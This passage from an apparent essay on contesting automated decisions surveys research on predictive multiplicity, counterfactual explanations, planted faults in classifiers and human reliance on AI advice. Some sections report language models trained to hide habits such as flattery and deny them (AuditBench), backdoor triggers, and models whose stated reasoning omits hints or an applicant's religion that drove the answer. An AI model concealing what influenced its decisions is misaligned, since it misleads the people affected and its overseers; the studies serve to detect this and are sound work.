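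Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, tested how many models this takes. They call the smaller share the conflict ratio and would send people with a high ratio to human oversight. For a simplified version of the COMPAS data, an exhaustive search found over two million sufficiently good decision trees, and for 52% of people at least two of these trees disagreed. With only 500 trees, they found conflicts for 48%. The models have to differ in their training data as well as their settings, because those trained on a single sample agreed too often. Other experiments in the paper counted a model as comparable if it was up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, and a bank could fairly object that such a model is not equally good.

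Marx and colleagues studied eight American datasets, mostly on rearrest, and considered every linear model within one percentage point of the best. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people could get conflicting answers from these models. In the COMPAS data on rearrest for any crime, the figure was 44%, and replacing the best model with a single rival could change the answer for 17%. For violent crime, the choice of model could change the answer for 73% of African Americans and 37% of white people.

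In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found more agreement. They built 78 almost equally accurate alternatives to RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people released in 2019, and two models picked at random agreed on about 91% of them.

The contrast with COMPAS is smaller than it looks. The 44% should be compared with the roughly 30% of people for whom at least one of the 78 models disagreed. The 9% is an average over pairs of models, whereas the 17% is the largest difference that Marx and colleagues could find. The Catalan models also had to satisfy extra conditions, such as never raising a person's score for progress in rehabilitation, which rules out some competing models. The 78 models are only a sample, and a limited search can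 miss conflicts. When Marx and colleagues tried a cruder search on the COMPAS data, they found conflicts for 10% of people instead of 44%.

In Catalonia, the models disagreed mainly about people near the threshold. If the bank's models put Dana's chance of repaying between 0.78 and 0.82, their estimates are close, and their votes differ only because the threshold falls within that range. If the estimates run from 0.5 to 0.95, the bank doesn't know how likely she is to repay. Either case can produce a split of 37 to 63, so she would need to see the estimates as well as the votes.

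Freiesleben and colleagues treat this kind of conflict as evidence that can justify reversing a decision, because the bank has no better reason to trust the model it used than the alternatives. This seems to me a stronger argument that the decision was arbitrary than that it was wrong.

 

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) says, more cautiously, that a borrower may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved them.

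Singh and Castillo would settle such conflicts in the person's favour by giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal" because prisoners can benefit from the other models without knowing about them. In their test, the rule wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for single models of the same type, but it missed 31% of those who did, compared with 17%. The tool now in use wrongly flags only 5% but misses 84%, so switching to the new rule would increase false positives overall.

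### Wrong inputs and overlooked facts

The case for reversal is clearer when an input was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues require the person to prove the true value and show that the model would decide differently with it. They also assume that the model is correct, and a bank that relies on the model can hardly dispute that assumption.

Removing the namesake's wages lowers Dana's fraud-check score from 80 to 50, below the threshold of 70. If the threshold had been 45, the mistake would not have changed the result. Someone has to run the corrected file through the system to find out whether the mistake mattered. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, which would let them try a limited set of other inputs. They think European data protection law may already entitle people to it.

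Two other faults in Dana's score are similar. The faulty date comparison produces an input saying that she moved in the past year, and the averaging produces one saying that she earned more than she declared. Both inputs are false, even if every record behind them is accurate.

Sometimes the inputs are correct but leave out something important. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and Dana might explain that she moved because of a fire. Such a fact shows the decision was wrong if adding it to the inputs reverses the answer they justify. The vegan patient's thalassemia is another example, because it undermines a prediction that may be reasonable for vegans in general.

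The bank usually has no model that includes the new fact, so Dana has to argue that it changes her probability of default by enough to cross the threshold, and the two sides end up negotiating. In some cases no such fact exists, as when an applicant looks certain to default and then wins the lottery.

Freiesleben and colleagues use a theorem to support the duty to consider new facts. Under this theorem, a perfect model with more features makes, on average, no more wrong decisions than a perfect model with fewer. If every wrong decision counts equally, this is guaranteed only at a threshold of 0.5. For example, a bank might approve anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If 200 applicants each have an 82% chance, the bank approves them all and is wrong about 36 of them. If a new fact then divides them into 100 people with an 89% chance and 100 with a 75% chance, the bank refuses the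 second group. It is now wrong about 86 people, because 11 of those it approves won't repay and 75 of those it refuses would have repaid.

The bank still gains from the new fact. A threshold of 0.8 implies that the bank considers a default four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid, and by that measure its losses fall from 144 to 119. So the argument for considering all the evidence still holds, but better evidence can serve the bank's aims and still lead it to wrongly refuse more applicants.

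### Forbidden factors and selective explanations

Counterfactuals are most useful in cases of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. Huang and Grote think that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough on its own to contest a rejection. The counterfactual can't prove that the employer misjudged the applicant's abilities, but she doesn't have to show that, because her complaint is that her race changed the result.

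Other complaints need more evidence than the counterfactual. Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected after a personality test, would first need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would then have to show that his bipolar disorder lowered his result but didn't affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant making the same claim might have none.

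Counterfactuals are also an unreliable way to find wrong inputs. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose debt figures are outdated. She would spot the error only if the bank's counterfactual happened to mention her debts.

Checking for discrimination takes many counterfactuals. An employer's model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. If each forbidden factor has two values, two factors require three tests and ten require 1,023, because each added factor roughly doubles the number. Even testing every combination can miss indirect discrimination like that in Dana's fraud score, which would stay the same if her file listed her as a man.

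An employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can choose a harmless one. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking", and they propose that decision makers give the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote find this insufficient, because an applicant should be able to contest a rejection if a different race would have changed the result, even if race was not the main reason.

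Huang and Grote would let people ask the model their own questions. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better test result, and then with a different race, instead of being told that a PhD would have helped. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone who asks enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Huang and Grote don't propose a number. If ten factors are forbidden, no realistic limit would allow an applicant enough questions to rule out discrimination, though she might still find it.

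People may also not know what to ask. A patient with a headache knows more about his life than his doctor does, but may not realise which part of it matters. Huang and Grote therefore propose caseworkers who know the system and have seen earlier disputes. They admit that caseworkers would make counterfactuals much more expensive than their supporters hoped, and that people who are already well off may be better at using what they learn to game the system.

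Huang and Grote's proposal is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want. The main difference is that Huang and Grote want the questions to help people who are still looking for the problem, while Freiesleben and colleagues have in mind someone who already knows which input is wrong and needs to show that it mattered.

### Enough for a review, or enough to reverse

Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to start a review, which they call the triggering standard, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask for enough to reverse the decision, the overturn standard. An explanation can meet the triggering standard without meeting the overturn standard, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

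In the German applicant's case, if requests for 1,344 and 1,382 deserve the same answer, exactly one of the tree's two answers is wrong. This doesn't prove that the refusal was the wrong one, so it doesn't meet the overturn standard. But it narrows the error to two decisions, which is far more specific than saying that most models are wrong somewhere. It should be enough for a loan officer to reopen the file.

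The 37 to 63 split also fits the triggering standard better, although Freiesleben and colleagues list it as a ground for reversal. It shows that the bank's answer depended heavily on which model it happened to use, but not whether the answer was wrong. A wrong input that changed the result can meet both standards, because the bank has no reason to stand by a decision that its own model would not make with the correct input.

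A triggering standard needs a cut-off. If one conflicting model were enough, about 30% of the people in the Catalan test would qualify for a review. If an agency required a conflict ratio above 0.4, far fewer would qualify, and Dana, at 0.37, would not.

The two papers still differ on whether explanations are worth providing. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a bank which offers only explanations has not done enough to let people contest its decisions. Huang and Grote agree that a single counterfactual is seldom enough, but would keep counterfactuals as a way to start a review, with caseworkers to help. It matters a great deal to Dana that starting a review should require little evidence, because she can't check the bank's records or train rival models as the bank can.

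## Tests with planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a working fraud check, so it is hard to test whether explanations reveal them. Researchers avoid this problem by building a fault into a model. They alter the training data so that the model learns a bad rule, confirm that it has learned it, and check whether an explanation points to that rule. A good test also applies the explanation method to a sound model, since a method that reports a fault in every model is useless.

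Most of these tests use pictures, and the explanation is usually a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that mattered most to the output. Anyone can then see whether the coloured area covers the fault. A similar fault could occur in welfare if the agency replaced Dana's table with a model that learns from past investigations. If one local office used to record almost everyone it investigated as a fraudster, the model might learn to treat that office's code as a sign of fraud.

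### Four faults in picture classifiers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes early tests with faults planted in the training data, the model and its inputs.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Weight on the background |
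| Wrong labels | Swapped "bird" and "dog" on 10% of the training pictures | Nearly the same image whether the label was right or wrong |
| Damaged model | Reset a trained network's weights, layer by layer | With several methods, hardly any change after the upper layers were gone |
| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothes to models trained on other things | In some cases, much the same image as from a model trained on clothes |

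The model trained on images with misleading backgrounds had clearly learned them, because it told empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy. Heatmaps exposed this fault well but were poor at exposing the others. Their failure to expose wrong labels is worrying for welfare, because heatmaps like these would give little sign that an agency had trained its model on honest people recorded as fraudsters.

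The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, the model's answers and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. With two of the three heatmap methods, the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, it was 3 for both. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because they could see that the breed names were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that these results may not carry over to tasks in which people have no prior knowledge, and Dana's official can't tell by looking whether Dana cheated.

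Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that ordinary accuracy figures are enough to expose a model that gives wrong breed names. Explanations are most needed for a model that, like the background model, gives right answers for wrong reasons.

### The hospital tag, the stripe and the blur

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the background of an image knows where to look on the heatmap. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the engineer has no such suspicion. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, and planted one of three signals: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slight blur of the background. For example, they put the tag on every hand X-ray of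 a child before puberty, so the model could estimate bone age from the tag instead of the bones.

To confirm that a model depended on the signal, they took pictures without it that the model had put in some other class. They then added the signal and counted how many moved to the class that went with it:

spurious score = share of these pictures that switch to the linked class when the signal is added

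If the tag changes the model's prediction to "before puberty" for 180 of 200 adult hands, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as defective if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score stayed below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then scored the similarity of the heatmaps, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across four heatmap methods for the hospital tag. The false-alarm measure has two versions.

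| Measure | What it compares | Hands | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Defective model's heatmap of a tagged picture, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | Defective and sound models' heatmaps of an untagged picture | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |
| False alarm | Defective and sound models' heatmaps of a tagged picture | 0.51–0.68 | 0.59–0.73 |
| False alarm, against the tag | Sound model's heatmap of a tagged picture, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |

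A heatmap that highlights the tag is poor evidence that the model relies on it. An engineer who suspects the tag and has a tagged picture will see the tag highlighted whether the model is defective or sound. On the dog pictures, the simplest method matched the tag slightly better in the sound model (0.76) than in the defective one (0.71).

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged pictures don't alert an engineer to the problem, but the cause-for-concern scores support this less firmly than the researchers suggest. On the hand pictures, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the defective model's heatmaps did look different from the sound model's. But an engineer usually has no sound model to compare with, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Similarly, explanations given to claimants from other offices might not reveal that the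 system treats one office's code as a sign of fraud. The blur was harder to detect than the tag, and the heatmap methods struggled to show it even when the researchers knew it was there.

Two other kinds of explanation had the same weakness. A concept test measures whether a model depends on something the engineer names, such as hospital tags. It detected the tag and the stripe without false alarms but missed the blur, and the engineer has to think of tags first. The other method lists the training pictures that most influenced a result. Tagged pictures appeared in the list more often for a defective model, provided the engineer started from a tagged picture.

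In the accompanying study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers told a random half of them which kinds of misleading signal to expect. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
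| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful about the defective model, but only enough to move them from "probably" to undecided. People decided against it only when they had both the warning and the concept test. Those shown influential training pictures gave both models a 3, so the pictures didn't help them tell the models apart.

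### Later tests

Some later results are more favorable to explanations. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) first identifies a flaw in a common way of grading heatmaps, which is to delete the features a method ranks highest and see how far the model's score falls. In one example, deleting the features chosen by two respected methods lowered the score by 72%, but deleting features at random lowered it by 88%. The paper's own test gradually trains a model to respond to a hidden trigger and checks whether the heatmap moves onto the trigger at the same pace. Some methods did well on this test, including one that had done poorly in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a patch planted in pictures of dogs. When more of the dogs carried the patch, the model more often mistook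 a ship with the patch for a dog, and the explanation pointed more strongly to the patch.

These results don't contradict the 2022 study, because in both tests the inputs contained the fault and the researchers knew where it was. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) comes closer to the situation of an engineer who doesn't suspect the fault. Its method describes the recurring sounds that a model relies on, so nobody has to guess the fault beforehand. The researchers planted five misleading sounds, and the models learned to rely on four of them. The method described three of those four clearly, but described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms. Four learned faults are few, but the result suggests that the failure in the 2022 study was partly due to the methods available then.

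In the largest recent test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained 56 language models to have a hidden habit, such as flattering the user, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then tried to identify each model's habit, with ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58% using its best tool, which put many varied prompts to the model. Tools that read the model's internal states did worse than the best questioning tools. Even with the best tool, the investigator failed in about two attempts in five, although it had been told that each model had a hidden habit.

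### Cues that change a language model's answer

Language models can also write out their reasons, often as a "chain of thought" before the answer. Researchers plant hints to test whether these reasons are faithful, meaning that they include what actually influenced the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to another option, and pick out the cases where the model switches to that option. The hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful account should mention it.

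Anthropic's study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this test well known. It used six kinds of hint, including a leaked answer key and a remark that a professor favours one option. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

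Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, and found that they acknowledged the hints much more often, from 39.7% to 89.9% of the time depending on the model. The average was about 70% over 10,276 changed answers. Models least often acknowledged a hint that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%). Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, higher than in the earlier test, perhaps partly because the new hints were more explicit.

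The newest measurement comes from a 2026 blog post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, produced with help from an automated research system at the safety organisation Redwood Research. All thirty models tested, including ten of Anthropic's, still follow such hints, although Anthropic had written that its recent models do so too rarely for the test to work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints comparatively often and rarely say so, whereas the older GPT-5 was fairly open about it. However, many new models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out an acknowledgement that appears in the full text.

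The post's attempt to reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 figures from Anthropic's study also failed, partly, it seems, because of the grader. The grader is another language model that judges whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and an older grader found far less acknowledgement than a newer one in the same texts. Young's results also varied with the grading method. Two ways of grading the same answers gave average acknowledgement rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, and for one model the rates were 68.3% and 98.9%. The exact percentages therefore mean little, although neither method found that models always acknowledge what influenced them.

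Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful reasons without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found such reasons in answers to standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time.

### If a language model wrote Dana's letter

Loan decisions are closer to Dana's case than quiz questions are. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026) had seven language models decide on loans, job interviews and university places, and changed one detail of an application at a time. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the religion changed the decision, the stated reasons cited it in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair of applications with identical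 finances, the model treated the debts as an insurmountable problem in one and outweighed by good credit in the other.

The refused applicant in that pair would read that her debts were too high. The reason is sensible and the figures behind it are correct, so she would find nothing to object to, even though the sentence about religion caused the refusal. Such effects were small, mostly three to five percentage points in the hiring test, and the models openly cited many other factors. But an applicant cannot tell from her letter whether her case is one of the few affected.

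Suppose the agency lets a language model read Dana's file, decide and write the letter, and the file contains an old note by a caseworker who thought she was cheating. This resembles the hint about the professor. In Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the same 12 models followed a misleading hint in 10,506 cases, and a search for telltale words showed where they mentioned it:

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
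|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

If letters followed this pattern, about a third would mention the caseworker's note. A reviewer who also read the model's reasoning would find the note mentioned there in most of the other cases, which is a good reason to store that reasoning with the file. The rate of disclosure in real letters could be higher, because the models in the test were asked only to choose an option, not to list their reasons. It could also be lower, because a word search counts any mention of a hint, even one that doesn't admit the hint's influence.

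Dana could refute every reason in her letter and still lose if the decision depended on the note. The agency could test this by running her file again without the note, several times because a language model's answers vary. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test on thousands of odd responses. In one case, a model misread a line of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two misleading terms in the code, it made the mistake once in 30. A full investigation included several such experiments and cost about one or two dollars. An agency could afford that for every disputed letter, but Dana cannot run the test unless the agency gives her access.

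The problem is smaller if the points table makes the decision and the language model only puts it into words. An official can then check the letter line by line against the four items, but the agency might as well send Dana the table instead.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known error found by reading a model comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a model that learned readable rules from the same data included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that relied on the rule could have sent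 these patients home.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same thing, and they could not check what else it had learned. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the data. This model shows the effect of each factor as a graph, which doctors could correct by hand. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with others like it.

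This is strong evidence for readable models, because nobody had planted the fault or told anyone to look for it. Accuracy checks would have missed it, because patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital's records, and a random sample of those records would have confirmed the rule. The harm would have appeared only after doctors began to act on the rule. Still, the rule was short, and its readers knew that asthma is dangerous.

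The case is less informative about post-hoc explanations, because people read the model itself. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that audits using such explanations have repeatedly uncovered hidden faults in otherwise accurate models. These audits show that explanations can work, but the record leaves out any faults they missed. It is also hard to know whether the explanations were needed. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool for reading a language model's internal states had suggested why the model misbehaved. In each case, another language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

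### Real faults and ordinary readers

Researchers decide which faults to plant and how often, so these tests can't show how common faults are in fraud checks or risk scores. Even if a method finds 90% of planted faults, the models that agencies use could contain many faults or none.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that had helped investigators find planted habits in language models. They found that none of the three improved predictions of what would change behaviour that had arisen without planting. Their explanation is that a planted habit shows up inside the model as something foreign to the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural mistake is usually an ordinary part of the input. Idahl and colleagues make a similar complaint about tests in which researchers planted the words "text" and "video" at random places in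 film reviews. The resulting sentences were so odd that people could spot the fault without an explanation.

Planted faults sometimes barely affect a model's behaviour. Before using 13 of the AuditBench models, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether each one showed its planted habit in more than half of the situations meant to provoke it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. If a model barely has a habit, an explanation's failure to reveal it is weak evidence against the explanation.

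Most tests also give people cases that reveal the fault. To show how much this matters, Idahl and colleagues removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews, so that a model trained on the rest learned to treat the word as praise. The model did no better than chance on reviews containing the word, but these were fewer than 3.3% of all reviews. Someone who reads explanations for 40 randomly chosen reviews has at most a 74% chance of seeing at least one that reveals the fault, and would need to read about 90 for a 95% chance. Dana's official has forty files a day, gets no explanations, and has not been asked to look for a fault in the software.

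## Experiments on whether people notice wrong decisions

Officials and claimants usually have to decide whether to accept a single output, such as a score or a letter, without examining the whole model. Researchers study this decision by showing people a series of outputs, some of them wrong, and varying how much explanation comes with each one.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of success in such experiments. If a system is right 75% of the time, someone who accepts every output is also right 75% of the time and never notices an error. Researchers can tell whether an explanation helps only if they measure how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. A useful explanation widens the gap between these two rates instead of merely persuading people to accept more outputs of both kinds.

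### The apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. The model was a simple weighted sum that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some people saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. Another version of the model used eight facts about the apartment instead of two. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their estimates came from how the model was presented.

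In the first experiment, 1,250 people judged ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones. The odder of the two, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price.

People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at guessing its predictions, but on ordinary apartments they followed them no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight facts. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the workings of either version corrected the inflated price less than people who didn't.

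The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused the first group. But it didn't happen in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before they learned that there was a model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible reasons for this. Seeing the model's workings might distract people from the apartment itself, or people might stick to a number they had already written down. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who understood the model well would have guessed a high price.

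The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guess about the model. People who saw the model's workings still corrected its mistakes less, so the guess cannot be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a notice in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the notice, people moved further from the model's price, and there was no longer a significant difference between those who saw the workings and those who didn't. The notice added no information to what was already on the screen, so its effect fits the idea that people had overlooked the bathrooms.

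The researchers found the weakness by looking at how much the model added for a bathroom, then designed an apartment to exploit it. Seeing the model's workings therefore helped people who were looking for a fault in it, but hindered people who were pricing one apartment after another. If the same holds for welfare, the agency's analyst has good reason to study the points table, but showing its four items to Dana's official might not help much. A note beside the score that Dana's pay fell by 70% in July might help more.

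Such a notice works only if somebody knows in advance what counts as unusual. The researchers knew because they had made up the apartments. An agency could program a warning about sudden drops in pay, but it could warn about fires only if the form had a field for them.

### Arguments for an answer, and arguments against it

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted a task in which people couldn't check the answer themselves. They gave each participant, all high-school graduates, eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an argument about a problem, but usually not enough to solve it.

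The experiment had five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only a language model's answer. The second also saw the full reasoning that the model had written before answering, and the third saw a summary of that reasoning. The fourth read a case for the answer, which another language model wrote whether or not the answer was right. The fifth read arguments both for and against the answer. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

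Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

The last column of the table is the difference between the first two.

| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | False trust | Gap in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% | 6.2 points |
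| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 20.8 points |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's abstract. According to the abstract, reasoning texts and one-sided explanations were persuasive but not informative, and only arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the table, every kind of explanation widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, and full reasoning widened it as much as arguments for and against. Those two groups were also equally accurate. The group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust.

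Only the one-sided case made people accept more wrong answers than the answer alone did (58.0% against 54.2%). In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to limited knowledge, which left people unable to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups a basis for judging the answers.

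The group shown arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point difference from the answer-only group could easily be due to chance.

There is still good reason to think that arguments on both sides might help. A capable language model can write a convincing case for a wrong answer, so such a case is weak evidence that the answer is right. If the model must also argue against the answer, it may be able to point to a real mistake when the answer is wrong, but will have only weak objections when it is right. The reader can then compare the two sides. Palod and colleagues liken this to asking the reviewers of a research paper for its strengths and weaknesses, and leaving the decision to someone who weighs both. However, people who read objections also accepted fewer correct answers than people who read only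 the case in favour.

In Dana's file, the case for fraud would be that the tax office's figure is higher than the pay she declared. The case against would be that the tax figure covers a whole year, and her pay fell halfway through it. An official could grasp that in a few seconds. But the fire isn't in the file, so a model given only the file could not include it.

Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided case helpful 83.0% of the time, more often than any other explanation, although a different model had written it after the AI answered. They rated the full reasoning helpful least often, at 56.5%. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. An agency that surveys claimants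 about whether its letters are helpful could therefore choose the most persuasive letter, and claimants who find a letter unconvincing may have noticed an error in the decision.

### When people can open the evidence

Many real disputes involve something people can check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict of true or false. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click once to open the two documents the model had based its verdict on, and they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

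Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how often they used the verdicts, even when the explanation was just a sentence repeating the verdict and the model's degree of certainty. Participants said they had relied on the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than on anything else.

Everyone in this experiment could open the documents, so it doesn't show how much worse people would have done without them. The gap is also hard to compare with the one in Palod and colleagues' study, since asking for more research is easier than declaring an answer wrong. The experiment does suggest that people may rely on an explanation instead of checking every document. Among people without a real explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. In Dana's case, the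 equivalent document is the tax record, and an official who has read a fluent paragraph about her earnings may be less likely to open it.

### Advice about used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested advice from a multi-modal system, one that combines different kinds of input. The language model GPT-5.1 used photographs of a used car and data such as its age and mileage to classify the asking price as reasonable or too high. Three car experts had settled the correct answers beforehand. The 240 participants had all bought or assessed used cars before, and each judged 16 cars. The advice was right for 75% of the cars.

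Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice about as often with an explanation (37.7%) as without one (40.0%). They therefore made more correct decisions, but mainly because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Even the group with the most information decided correctly only 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice.

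The researchers also told some people what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the data alone. This raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but it cut rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect came entirely from cars for which the two conclusions agreed. For those cars, people who saw both conclusions rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice, while people who saw only the overall conclusion rejected 37.5%. When the two conclusions differed, seeing them had almost no effect.

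Agreement between the two conclusions was not a good reason to trust the advice more, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. They did not tell participants this. Both conclusions also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake. Two fraud warnings could mislead an official in the same way if both depended on one false tax record.

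Whether more agreement with a system is good depends on how often the system is right. The next table applies the rates from the car experiment to two systems. One gives correct advice 75% of the time, as in the experiment, and the other 25% of the time, like the flags in the earlier example of 100,000 claims.

| What people saw | Correct decisions if 75% of the advice is right | Correct decisions if 25% of the advice is right |
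|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.4% | 47.5% |
| Explanation | 65.4% | 46.9% |
| Overall verdict only | 62.8% | 48.9% |
| Verdicts from photographs and data as well | 65.0% | 45.5% |

The extra information improves decisions in the first column and makes them worse in the second, though explanations do so only slightly. The calculation assumes that people would keep accepting and rejecting advice at the same rates. They might become more suspicious if they found out that most flags were wrong, but the way Dana's agency records its results hides this from its officials.

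The effect of explanations also varies with the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies. In one task, people who read explanations agreed with correct predictions most often and were also best at recovering from wrong ones. In another, a set of abstract visual puzzles, those who read explanations recovered from wrong predictions least often, although the differences there were not statistically significant.

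### People who knew the model was flawed

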